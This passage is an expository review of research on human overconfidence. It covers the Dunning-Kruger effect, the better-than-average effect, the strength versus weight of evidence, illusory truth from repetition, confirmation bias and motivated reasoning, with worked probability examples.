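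In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) blamed that gap on the questions. They argued that people answer from clues and base their confidence on how often each clue has worked before. A student who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. If that clue picks the larger city 80% of the time, she is right to be 80% confident. But quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, where good clues fail. For example, most people know that Rome is warmer than New York and wrongly infer that it is further south.

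The researchers tested this by drawing large German cities at random and asking students about pairs of them. The students were 70.8% confident on average and got 71.7% right. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, the same students were 66.7% confident and got only 52.9% right.

This is good evidence that we can't infer how overconfident people are in everyday life from their overconfidence on trivia quizzes, but weaker evidence that tricky questions cause that overconfidence. Moore and Healy point out that a random sample includes some very easy questions, on which their model also predicts less overestimation. The city questions were easier, so we can't use the comparison to distinguish between the two explanations.

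In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed the evidence and found little overconfidence in studies that sampled questions representatively. They argued that two features of the method exaggerate the hard-easy effect. One is the limited range of the confidence scale. When people guess on a two-option question, the right confidence is 50%, the lowest they can give, so any error in their rating makes them look overconfident. On questions that everyone gets right, the right confidence is 100%, the highest they can give, so any error makes them look underconfident.

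The other problem is that researchers use the same scores to decide which questions are hard and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose people are 70% confident on two equally difficult sets of questions, but by luck they get 60% right on one and 80% on the other. The first set looks hard and shows 10 points of overconfidence, while the second looks easy and shows 10 points of underconfidence.

Neither the choice of questions nor this kind of luck can explain the results of an experiment by Prims and Moore, because everyone saw the same photographs and the researchers set the difficulty in advance. Some participants earned a point for guessing within 40 pounds of the pictured person's weight, while others had to guess within 3 pounds. Participants with the generous margin underestimated their scores by 1.93 points out of ten, while those with the strict margin overestimated theirs by 1.35.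 These results fit Moore and Healy's explanation well, since people who can't tell exactly how close their guesses were will estimate scores nearer the middle of the scale.

### Can most people be better than average?

In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93% of American students and 69% of Swedish students rated themselves as more skilful drivers than the median driver in their group. At most half of a group can be above its median, so psychologists have often taken such results as proof that people overrate themselves.

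But people usually rate themselves below the median on hard tasks such as juggling and riding a unicycle, Moore and Healy note. In one study they cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. New drivers think they are worse than average and experienced drivers think they are better, as the model predicts for a skill that becomes easier with practice.

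Benoît and Dubra (2011) proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* that nearly everyone in a group can rationally believe that they are probably better than the median. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are good and never crash, while each of the other 50 has a 40% chance of having crashed by now. On average, 20 drivers have crashed and know that they are bad. The other 80 have clean records, and 50 of them are good, so it is rational for all 80 to be 62.5% confident that they are in the better half.

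This explanation has a limit. If everyone is rational and understands how skill is distributed, their probabilities of being in the top half must average 50%, as they do in the example, with 80 drivers at 62.5% and 20 at zero. Likewise, if people say they are in the top 10% whenever they think it at least 50% likely, no more than 20% of a rational population can say so. Svenson's 93% is within the limit for the top half, so it alone doesn't show that anyone was irrational.

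Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) designed tests that could show overplacement, in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* They measured how strongly people believed they had done better than others on easy quizzes, not just how many believed it. As a group, the participants placed themselves higher than rational people who understood the quizzes could have. So some overplacement is real, but the familiar surveys of drivers are poor evidence of it.

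### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who are bad at something are also bad at noticing it. They ran four studies with Cornell University students, testing humor, grammar and logical reasoning. The humor test compared students' ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%. Students in the top quarter rated themselves too low.

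Kruger and Dunning explained the two errors differently. They argued that weak students lack the skill they need to recognise their mistakes, since spotting an ungrammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one. Strong students judge their own answers fairly well, but assume that others find the test just as easy.

Kruger and Dunning tested this explanation in two ways. In one study, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to mark other people's grammar tests. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank, as if they had discovered how badly others did, while the bottom students didn't lower theirs. In another study, they gave some students a short lesson in solving the logic problems, and the weak students among them then rated their earlier performance more accurately. That result fits the explanation, but anyone who gets better evidence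 about their answers should judge them better, even if they weren't unusually bad at judging them before.

The main objection is that the famous graph would look much the same if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Krueger and Mueller (2002) made a version of this argument in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* Suppose people put themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and their self-ratings rise by 0.3 points for each point of true percentile. Then

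average self-rating = 50 + 0.3 × true percentile.

People in the bottom quarter have an average true percentile of 12.5, so they rate themselves at about 54, which is about 41 points too high. People in the top quarter average 87.5 and rate themselves at about 76, which is about 11 points too low. The same equation describes everyone, and we can assume that individual ratings are scattered equally widely around it, so the bottom quarter has no less insight than the top. It looks worse only because the general tendency to rate oneself too high adds to its overestimate and partly cancels the top quarter's underestimate.

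If so, a task that makes people rate themselves too low should reverse the pattern. If the average self-rating fell to the 35th percentile and everything else stayed the same, the bottom quarter would rate themselves only 11 points too high, and the top quarter 41 points too low. In *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found such a reversal on their harder tasks, where the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst.

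Luck on the test adds to the apparent effect. The bottom quarter includes some people who scored below their usual ability, and their self-ratings may be reasonable judgments of that ability.

Weak performers still judge themselves poorly. A slope of 0.3 is very shallow, and in the first example someone at the 12th percentile believes she is above average. The dispute is over whether she knows less about her own performance than others know about theirs.

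*The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) tested whether less able people have less insight into their own ability. In the study, 929 people estimated their own intelligence and took a test of visual reasoning. If less able people have less insight, their estimates should be more widely scattered around the trend relating estimates to test scores, and that trend should be flatter at the low end. Neither pattern was statistically significant. This is good evidence against a large difference in insight, but a single rating of one's general intelligence could easily miss a small one.

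Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of people and far more detailed data for *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers*. In their model, a person starts with some expectation of her ability, gets a fallible sense of whether each answer was right, and combines the two rationally. The model produces the Dunning–Kruger graph even if everyone is equally good at telling whether their answers are right. But it fitted the data better when it assumed that weaker performers were worse at this.

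These findings are compatible. The statistical explanation accounts for most of the graph, but weak performers are also somewhat worse at telling which of their answers are wrong. Some difference of this kind is almost unavoidable, since someone who guesses every answer can't tell which guesses were correct. This supports Kruger and Dunning's idea that people need the same knowledge to answer correctly and to recognize wrong answers, but not the popular belief that incompetent people are uniquely unable to see their faults.

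More recent work suggests that the pattern depends on people relying on their own skill. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people solved 20 law school admission problems with ChatGPT's help. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had worked without it, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual difference in overestimation between weak and strong performers disappeared. Perhaps being good at reasoning no longer helped people judge whether their answers were right, because a chatbot had supplied many of them.

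### Is overconfidence a stable trait?

Researchers now disagree about whether overconfidence is a stable trait. We often talk about it as one, like shyness, as if an overconfident person would be overconfident about most things and still be so next year.

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, asked 381 baseball fans to predict the winners of ten games, solve ten visual puzzles and guess ten people's weights. Fans who overestimated their scores on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.12. The average correlation for overplacement was 0.10. Some of the fans came back ten months later, and each measure correlated with its earlier value at between 0.17 and 0.46. Their scores on a questionnaire about willingness to consider opposing evidence were more stable, with a correlation of 0.71.

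Overprecision looked much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 between tasks. But the researchers calculated it by comparing how widely each person spread their predictions of other participants' scores with the actual variance of the scores, which was a fixed number for each task. The correlation may therefore reflect only people's habits in filling in that kind of form. These participants were also underprecise on average.

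In a further study, Li and colleagues had people report how sure they were of their own estimated score in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar and a 90% range. If people had one clear sense of how sure they were, these reports should have agreed. The researchers simulated people who had such a sense but reported it with some error, and the simulated reports had an average correlation of 0.46. Real people's reports had an average correlation of 0.11. The researchers suspect that people make up a rough answer to each question when asked.

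Low correlations can also come from the way researchers calculate overconfidence. Accuracy on the baseball predictions was largely luck, and fans who expected a higher score did no better. Subtracting a score that depends on luck from someone's estimate adds noise, which can hide a consistent difference between people. When Li and colleagues looked only at confidence, it correlated positively across tasks.

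*Is Overconfidence a Trait?* is an adversarial collaboration in which two research teams agreed on a set of tests and registered their predictions before collecting data. They gave 942 American adults tasks in which success was apparently random, so that nobody could have good grounds for being more confident than anyone else. People who were more confident on one task tended to be more confident on the others. Li and colleagues, whose team took part in the collaboration, think it is a weakness that the study measured overconfidence in only one way, because people who habitually choose high numbers will look consistently overconfident.

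Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, argue more strongly that overconfidence is a trait. They acknowledge that single measures usually correlate only modestly, but when they analysed many measures together, they found a "core overconfidence" common to all three kinds. It was stable over short and long periods and was related to narcissism and open-minded thinking. The differences between people remained when the researchers minimised the correlations in accuracy between tasks.

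The evidence on who is overconfident is less clear. In Li and colleagues' first study, men placed themselves higher than women did on all three tasks. But men also scored higher on the baseball predictions and the puzzles, so they overplaced themselves more than women only when guessing weights. Prims and Moore found no clear link between age and overestimation or overplacement. Older people gave more precise probability estimates, but this difference disappeared when participants gave ranges instead.

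Much of the disagreement about whether overconfidence is a trait depends on how many measurements are taken. If overestimation on any two tasks correlates at 0.12, a standard formula for combining tests puts the reliability of an average at only 0.29 for three tasks and 0.73 for twenty, where 1 would be a perfectly consistent measure. A weak tendency can therefore be clear across many tasks even if it is almost undetectable in one. But adding more tests doesn't always help. Li and colleagues report that overestimation across all 18 of Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes had a reliability of just 0.21. Someone who badly overestimates her score on one quiz may well be accurate on the next, so a single result is weak evidence that she is an overconfident person.

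## How felt certainty grows without better evidence

People can become surer of a claim than they should be even when they have no stake in the answer. This can happen when they see a striking result, read a longer case file or read the same sentence a second time, because each of these is weaker evidence than it seems. Wanting a claim to be true can also make people surer of it, as the next section explains.

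### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

Two coins each land on one side 60% of the time, but you don't know which side either one favours. The first comes up heads in three tosses out of three, and the second in ten out of seventeen. These results are equally good evidence that a coin favours heads, though the three straight heads may look more convincing.

The probability of heads is 0.6 for a coin that favours heads and 0.4 for one that favours tails, so each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. In the longer sample, the seven tails cancel seven of the heads, leaving three extra heads, as in the shorter sample. Starting from even odds, either sample gives odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

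In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992), Griffin and Tversky argued that confidence depends too much on the *strength* of evidence and too little on its *weight*. Strength is how far the evidence leans one way, and weight is how much of it there is or how reliable it is. Their participants were 85% sure that a coin was biased toward heads after three heads in three tosses, but only 59.5% sure after ten heads in seventeen. Three straight heads look like a pattern, while ten heads and seven tails look close to an even split. People don't adjust enough for the number of tosses, so they are too sure after the three tosses and not sure enough after the seventeen.

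Griffin and Tversky had people imagine the tosses, and paid only the most accurate participant. In *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations* (2015), Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues used real dice and real bets. An experimenter secretly picked one of two cups and rolled the ten-sided dice inside it. In one cup, each die had six white sides and four blue ones, and in the other the colours were reversed. After hearing the result, 111 participants chose which cup to bet on at each of 19 odds, and the researchers estimated their confidence from the odds at which they switched cups.

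| Result | Correct probability | Griffin and Tversky | Antoniou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 77% | 85% | 68% |
| 10 to 7 | 77% | 59.5% | 60% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 11 to 6 | 88% | 64.5% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| 9 to 8 | 60% | 54.5% | 55% |

People were again surer after the more lopsided sample in each pair, but the average gap fell from 20.6 to 6.1 points.

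The bias can also be put as a formula. If a sample has *N* tosses and a strength of *S* = (heads − tails) / *N*, the correct log-odds of a heads bias are

log(1.5) × *N* × *S*.

Doubling either the number of tosses or the strength, with the other held fixed, should therefore double the log-odds. In Griffin and Tversky's data, doubling the number of tosses multiplied the log-odds by only about 1.24, while doubling the strength multiplied them by 1.75. In Antoniou and colleagues' data, the multipliers were 1.36 and 1.67.

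The participants in the dice experiment were underconfident in all six cases, even after three out of three. This result depends on a correction for caution, which Antoniou and colleagues measured in each person with separate lotteries. A cautious person may prefer a likely small win to an unlikely large one that is worth more on average, so her bets make her look surer than she is. Without the correction, estimated confidence after three out of three would have been 88%, well above the right answer. So there is good evidence that people respond more to strength than to weight, but weaker evidence that striking results make them overconfident in absolute terms.

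Griffin and Tversky also used the distinction to explain why people can be overconfident about the world but underconfident about themselves. In an early version of their paper, included in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), 111 students predicted public events, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would not lose either of their next two games. They were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted which of two political statements they would choose in a poll later in the term. They were 81% confident on average and right 87% of the time. People have a great deal of evidence about their own opinions, but it may leave only a moderate impression, so they underrate it.

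The two groups answered different kinds of questions, which could also explain the difference. But people showed a similar pattern when they predicted moves in the same game, a series of prisoner's dilemmas. They were overconfident about a player they had only briefly met and slightly underconfident about themselves.

### A longer file and half a story

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges a case study of Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran. Eight were clinical psychologists, and the rest were psychology students. They read the file in four parts: a short introduction, Kidd's childhood, his school and college years, and his army service and later life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how likely each answer was to be right.

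Their average confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%. They also changed fewer answers at each stage, as if the later parts had mainly added detail to an impression they had already formed.

The extra pages about Kidd barely helped anyone answer the questions, but they may have made the judges more confident by giving them a fuller and more coherent picture of him, which is closer to strength than to weight. That would reconcile this result with the coin study, where people responded too little to the amount of evidence even though each extra toss was informative. All the judges read about the same man, though, so we can't tell from this study how often more material has this effect. With a more revealing file, accuracy might have risen along with confidence.

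Feeling knowledgeable about a subject can also make people more willing to act on their judgments. Tversky describes an experiment with people who considered themselves experts on football but not politics, or the reverse. They predicted 20 football games and 20 political results, and gave the probability that each prediction was right. They then ranked sets of three bets that were equally good by their own estimates: a prediction in their strong subject, a prediction in their weak subject, and a lottery with the same probability of winning. They preferred betting on their strong subject to the lottery, and the lottery to betting on their weak subject. The lotteries had about a 70% chance of winning, while the predictions came true 65% of the time in the weak subject and 60% in the strong one.

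People can feel well informed even when half the relevant information is missing. In *The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher had 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay put and hope for rain. A control group read arguments for both options, while the other participants read arguments for only one. Those who read one side felt about as adequately informed as the control group, and just as competent to decide. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended a merger, compared with 55% of the control group and 25% of those who read only the case for staying.

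These readers reasonably leaned towards the side they had heard. But they mistakenly treated it as the whole case, having no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing. When some of them later read the other side, their recommendations as a group were close to the control group's, so the first article had not produced conviction in most of them.

Knowing that evidence is one-sided doesn't stop it from making people overconfident. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave people arguments from one side of a legal dispute and had them predict how jurors who had heard both sides would decide. Participants knew they had heard only one side, but they were more confident than people who had heard both, and generally less accurate. Having to assess the other side's case reduced the bias but did not remove it.

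### Evidence for and against a chosen answer

People may also know reasons for and against an answer but consider only those in favour when they judge how sure they are. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people choose between two answers to a question and then write a reason for their choice, a reason against it or one of each. Only writing a reason against it brought confidence closer to accuracy. Writing a reason in favour made no difference, perhaps because people had already thought of such reasons while choosing.

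Researchers who study perception have found a similar pattern, called the *positive-evidence bias*, in which people base their confidence on the evidence for the option they chose and neglect the evidence against it. For example, a person might watch a cloud of dots, some moving left and others right, and judge which direction is more common. An experimenter can add dots to both groups without making the choice easier. If confidence depended on the balance between the groups, it should stay the same, but people tend to become more confident with displays like this, apparently because more dots are moving in the direction they chose.

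Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, found the opposite in a different task. They reanalysed nine datasets in which 176 people saw eight coloured shapes, judged whether the average colour was more red or more blue, and rated their confidence. When the display was red on average, confidence depended most on the bluest shapes. It fell if the bluest shape was clearly blue rather than purple, but hardly changed with whether the reddest shape was vivid or dull.

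The researchers explain this by how people average colours. In their model, a shape's hue *C* is negative for blue and positive for red, with zero at the boundary. The mind converts each hue into a piece of evidence *E* before averaging:

*E* = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*C*/*d*))

The smaller *d* is, the more this conversion squeezes hues far from the boundary together. With *d* = 0.03, two strong blues at −0.19 and −0.14 become almost identical, at −0.996 and −0.981. Two purples at −0.020 and 0.017 move far apart, to −0.32 and 0.28. In a mostly red display, the bluest shapes are usually nearest the boundary, so differences among them have the largest effect on the choice and the confidence.

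If this is right, moving the boundary should change how much each shape affects confidence. In a new experiment, 32 people judged identical purple displays, sometimes deciding between purple and blue and sometimes between purple and red. Confidence depended more on the bluish shapes when the alternative was blue and more on the reddish ones when it was red, as the model predicted. A coding mistake made the choice between purple and red harder than the researchers had intended, but this doesn't undermine the result, since the purple displays were the same in both tasks.

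People don't always neglect evidence against their choice, and Boldt and colleagues suggest that whether they do depends on the task. In most earlier experiments, the evidence came in two separate kinds, such as leftward and rightward motion, so a person could attend to one and ignore the other. In their study, all the evidence lay on a single scale from blue to red. Reasons for and against an answer seem more like the two separate kinds, so the colour results don't cast much doubt on what Koriat and colleagues found.

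Some researchers also doubt that the positive-evidence bias is a mistake. Miyoshi and Lau (2020), in *A Decision-Congruent Heuristic Gives Superior Metacognitive Sensitivity Under Realistic Variance Assumptions*, argue that it can help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, suppose a blurred picture contains either a face or a house. If it contains a face, the evidence for a face varies a lot, because some faces are sharp and others faint. The evidence for the absent house is only visual noise, which varies less. Noise alone would rarely look very much like a face, so someone who answers "face" on very strong evidence for one is almost certainly right, and the evidence for a house adds little to that judgment.

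Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Statistics Support a Rational Account of Confidence Biases*. They trained artificial neural networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification was right, and the networks developed a positive-evidence bias that nobody had built in. On this view, people learn a rule that works well for ordinary vision but fails on the displays experimenters build. This is a good defence of the bias in perception, but it does not justify ignoring a good argument against one's answer to a quiz question.

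### Ease, repetition and insight

People also judge claims partly by how easy they feel to read. A reader may mistake this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for a sign that a claim is true.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read and others in colours that were harder to read. Although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the others.

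A related finding has not held up. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read them in a font that was hard to read. The researchers suggested that difficult print lowers people's confidence, so they think more carefully. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This doesn't refute Reber and Schwarz, who measured judgments of truth rather than success at puzzles, but it is a reason not to expect a hard-to-read font to correct overconfidence.

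Repetition is a more reliable cause. A familiar sentence is easier to process, and people often take it to be truer than a new one. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr showed people trivia statements and later asked them to rate the truth of those statements and new ones from 1 to 7. Across 567 people, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect was weaker after a month than on the first day, but still present. The researchers had committed to their method and predictions in advance, which makes the result more convincing.

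In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement raised participants' belief in it, even when it contradicted what they knew. One such statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

A claim that several people make independently is often more likely to be true, so it's reasonable to give familiar claims some credit. People go wrong when they count the same source twice. They may also learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were usually false, and they were then less likely to believe easy-to-read statements.

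A sudden insight can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020), 300 people read factual claims in which one word was an anagram, such as "ithlium" for "lithium". They tried to solve the anagram, then rated how true the claim was. They gave higher ratings when they had solved it, especially if they reported an "aha" moment, even when the claim was false. The insight was about the spelling of a word, but some of the resulting certainty seems to have carried over to the claim.

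Participants were not randomly assigned to have an "aha" moment, so those who had one may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have found the anagram easier to solve because the rest of the sentence already made sense to them. A follow-up, *Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022), reduces this concern. It found the same effect in 3,000 people using broad claims about life, such as "people's core qualities are fixed", which give much less help with an anagram. In a further experiment, the effect appeared only when the insight and the claim came at the same time, so a general good mood after solving a puzzle does not fully explain it.

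### How confidence affects the use of later evidence

Whatever makes people sure of a belief, their confidence can affect how they use new evidence. Some resistance to changing their minds is reasonable, since someone with strong grounds for a belief should need strong evidence to give it up. The resistance becomes a bias when they also give the new evidence less weight than it deserves.

*Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (Rollwage and Fleming, 2021) describes earlier brain recordings of people who received more evidence after making a choice. Their brains processed the new evidence largely without bias when they had been unsure of the choice, but favoured evidence that agreed with it when they had been highly confident.

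Rollwage and Fleming then used simulations to find out how much harm this does. Each simulated decision-maker, or *agent*, received a noisy piece of evidence, chose between two options, received another piece of evidence and made a final choice. They compared three kinds of agent:

- An unbiased agent combined the two pieces by the rules of probability.
- An agent with a simple confirmation bias gave extra weight to new evidence that agreed with its first choice and less weight to evidence that disagreed, however confident it was.
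- A confidence-weighted agent did the same only to the extent that it was confident. At 50% confidence it had no bias, and at 100% it could ignore contrary evidence completely.

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in its first choice (odds of 9 to 1), then gets evidence that favours the other option by 20 to 1. The unbiased agent ends up with odds of 9 to 20, or 31% confidence, and switches. With the bias at its maximum, the simple agent ignores the new evidence and stays at 90%. The confidence-weighted agent gives the evidence a fifth of its proper weight (on the log-odds scale), so its confidence falls only to 83% and it also keeps its choice. If it had started at 60%, it would have given the evidence four-fifths of its proper weight, so its confidence would have fallen to 12% and it would have switched.

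A strong simple bias lowered accuracy from about 85% to 77%. Accuracy fell most when the first evidence was weak and the next was reliable, because the agent then rejected the better evidence. The confidence-weighted agent did only slightly worse than the unbiased one, since it was usually less confident when its first choice was wrong.

Its success depended on how well its confidence tracked its errors, measured by the ratio of meta-*d'* to *d'*. It did worse than the unbiased agent when the ratio was below 1, and better, by up to 2 or 3 percentage points, when the ratio was above 1. An agent with a ratio above 1 sometimes detects that its first choice was probably wrong. Its confidence in that choice then falls below 50%, and it gives contrary evidence more weight than normal.

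The unbiased agent was at a disadvantage in that last comparison, however. To produce a ratio above 1, Rollwage and Fleming based confidence on an additional, partly independent impression of the evidence, which the unbiased agent never used. An agent that combined all three impressions by the rules of probability would do at least as well as either of these agents. The simulations therefore show that a second look at a decision is valuable and that weighting new evidence by confidence is one rough way to benefit from it, but not that discounting contrary evidence is useful in itself.

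Rollwage and Fleming argue that people often get a chance to reconsider, because they can notice a mistake moments after making it. But this helps only if their confidence falls when they are wrong. If someone is sure of a false claim because she has read it five times, her confidence doesn't fall, and it will make her discount the evidence that could correct her.

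## Motivated reasoning in people and how to tell it from honest updating

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning influenced by something other than the evidence, usually a wish for a particular conclusion to be true. Although most of us think we have seen it in other people, it is hard to demonstrate because people tend to want their beliefs to be true. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study against it may be protecting her opinion, or she may doubt the study because it conflicts with what she already believes.

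### Building a case for a conclusion

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to believe something tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and she believes it only if she succeeds. Her wish affects which memories she searches for and which rules of inference she applies. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her past successes more readily than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she has reasons, and she doesn't notice that other things she knows support the opposite conclusion. But if she has failed every exam, she may be unable to build a plausible case and have to accept that she is unlikely to do well.

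Motivated reasoning differs from rationalization, in which the reasons play no part in producing the conclusion. The student's memories do make her more confident, but she would have remembered other things if she had hoped for something else.

Kunda contrasts these wishes with the wish to be accurate. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that she reviews, people who expected to have to justify their judgments in a simulated murder trial relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of this requirement before they saw the evidence. The wish to be accurate therefore seems to change how people take information in. In another study, however, people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details and made worse predictions.

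Wanting something to be true could affect what people remember, what they choose to read or how they judge what they have read. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, find the clearest evidence for an effect on judgment. People remember information that suits their views slightly better on average, but results vary greatly between studies. They also prefer to read things they agree with, though some seek out the other side to rebut it. Remembering an opponent's argument well can therefore be as much a sign of motivated reasoning as remembering it badly, which makes studies of memory and reading habits hard to interpret.

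### Capital punishment and a strip of paper

The best-known experiment on judgment comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers showed 48 undergraduates, some of whom supported capital punishment and some of whom opposed it, two studies of whether it deters murder. One study seemed to show that it does, and the other that it doesn't. The researchers had invented both studies, and they swapped the methods for some of the students so that neither result always came with the better method. Each side still found the study that agreed with it more convincing and thought its procedures were better, which is called *biased assimilation*. Both sides also reported holding their original views more strongly after reading the same mixed evidence.

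People can reach the conclusion they want by looking harder for faults in unwelcome evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute those arguments and judged them weaker.

People can also demand more evidence before they accept bad news. In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People waited longer before accepting the result if an unchanged strip meant they had the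 deficiency, and were more likely to test themselves again.

### How prior beliefs can produce the same pattern

Psychologists raised a serious objection to such experiments in the 1970s, as Kunda recounts. People may reject unwelcome conclusions because those conclusions seem implausible given their existing beliefs. Most people who take a medical test believe they are healthy, so they expect the strip to turn green if green means healthy, and they give it more time. If green means ill, they expect no change and see none, so they have less reason to wait. Ditto and Lopez's participants could have behaved as they did even if they didn't care about the result.

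A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss, and it reports that some claim *H* is true. A believer who gives *H* a probability of 90% would expect an accurate source to report *H* with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

while a coin toss would report it with probability 0.5. Her confidence that the source is accurate should therefore rise from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50), or 62%. A sceptic who gives *H* only 10% would expect an accurate source to report *H* with probability 0.18, so his confidence in the source should fall to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. The two now disagree sharply about the source, although neither of them wanted anything.

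However, they haven't moved apart about *H*. The report multiplies each person's odds on *H* by 7/3, so the believer rises from 90% to 95% and the sceptic from 10% to 21%. Suppose a second, independent source of the same kind then reports that *H* is false. The two reports cancel, so both people return to their original confidence in *H*. This happens even though the believer ends up 60% confident that the first source is accurate and only 21% confident that the second is, which looks like biased assimilation.

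In this example, prior beliefs explain why people rate the evidence differently, but not why mixed evidence would push them further apart. An honest mistake could also explain the widening gap. The believer might use her opinion of *H* to decide how much to trust each source, then weigh the two reports as if that trust were independent of her opinion. This counts her opinion twice and raises her confidence in *H* from 90% to about 95%. The same mistake lowers the sceptic's confidence from 10% to about 5%. Even a perfect reasoner can move the "wrong" way if she has more complicated beliefs about how the evidence was produced.

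People's views may not move further apart very often. Lord and colleagues asked students how their views had changed, which is weaker evidence than comparing their views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found biased assimilation on two controversial issues, and polarization in the changes that people reported on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish people who go from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who had no view and form a moderate one. Only the first group has polarized, and Kuhn and Lao found that this was real but infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and found no evidence that people hold their views more strongly after reading information against those views.

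Biased assimilation is therefore well established, but we can infer little about motive from it. Prior beliefs don't necessarily make it reasonable, either. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that weighing new evidence against old is a good strategy only if the person acquired the old evidence in a reasonable way. If the believer reached 90% by reading only sources she liked, the calculation above is correct, but she shouldn't have started at 90%.

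### Can people rationally expect to drift apart?

A student who moves to a liberal city can often predict that she'll become more liberal, and a friend who stays in a conservative town can predict that he won't. This is a problem for the usual theory of rational belief, in which a person's confidence now should equal the confidence she expects, on average, to have later if she reasons well. If she expects good reasoning to make her more confident, she should be more confident already. On this theory, someone who can foresee which way her views will drift must expect to reason badly.

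In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that the theory fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it. His main example is a word puzzle. Haley sees letters with gaps, such as P-A-ET, and has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. If she finds "planet", she knows she should be certain. If she finds nothing, she may be missing something obvious, so it's less clear how confident she should be.

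Suppose half the puzzles have a solution, and Haley finds the word in half of those. On the standard theory, all she learns from a failed search is that it failed, so her confidence that there is a word should fall to 1/3. Dorst thinks she may also respond to a subtle hint that the letters look like a word, though she can't be sure she has noticed it. In his simplified model, this raises her confidence to 2/3 when there is a word she hasn't found.

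| | How often | Confidence on the standard theory | Confidence in Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Word not found | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Word found | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

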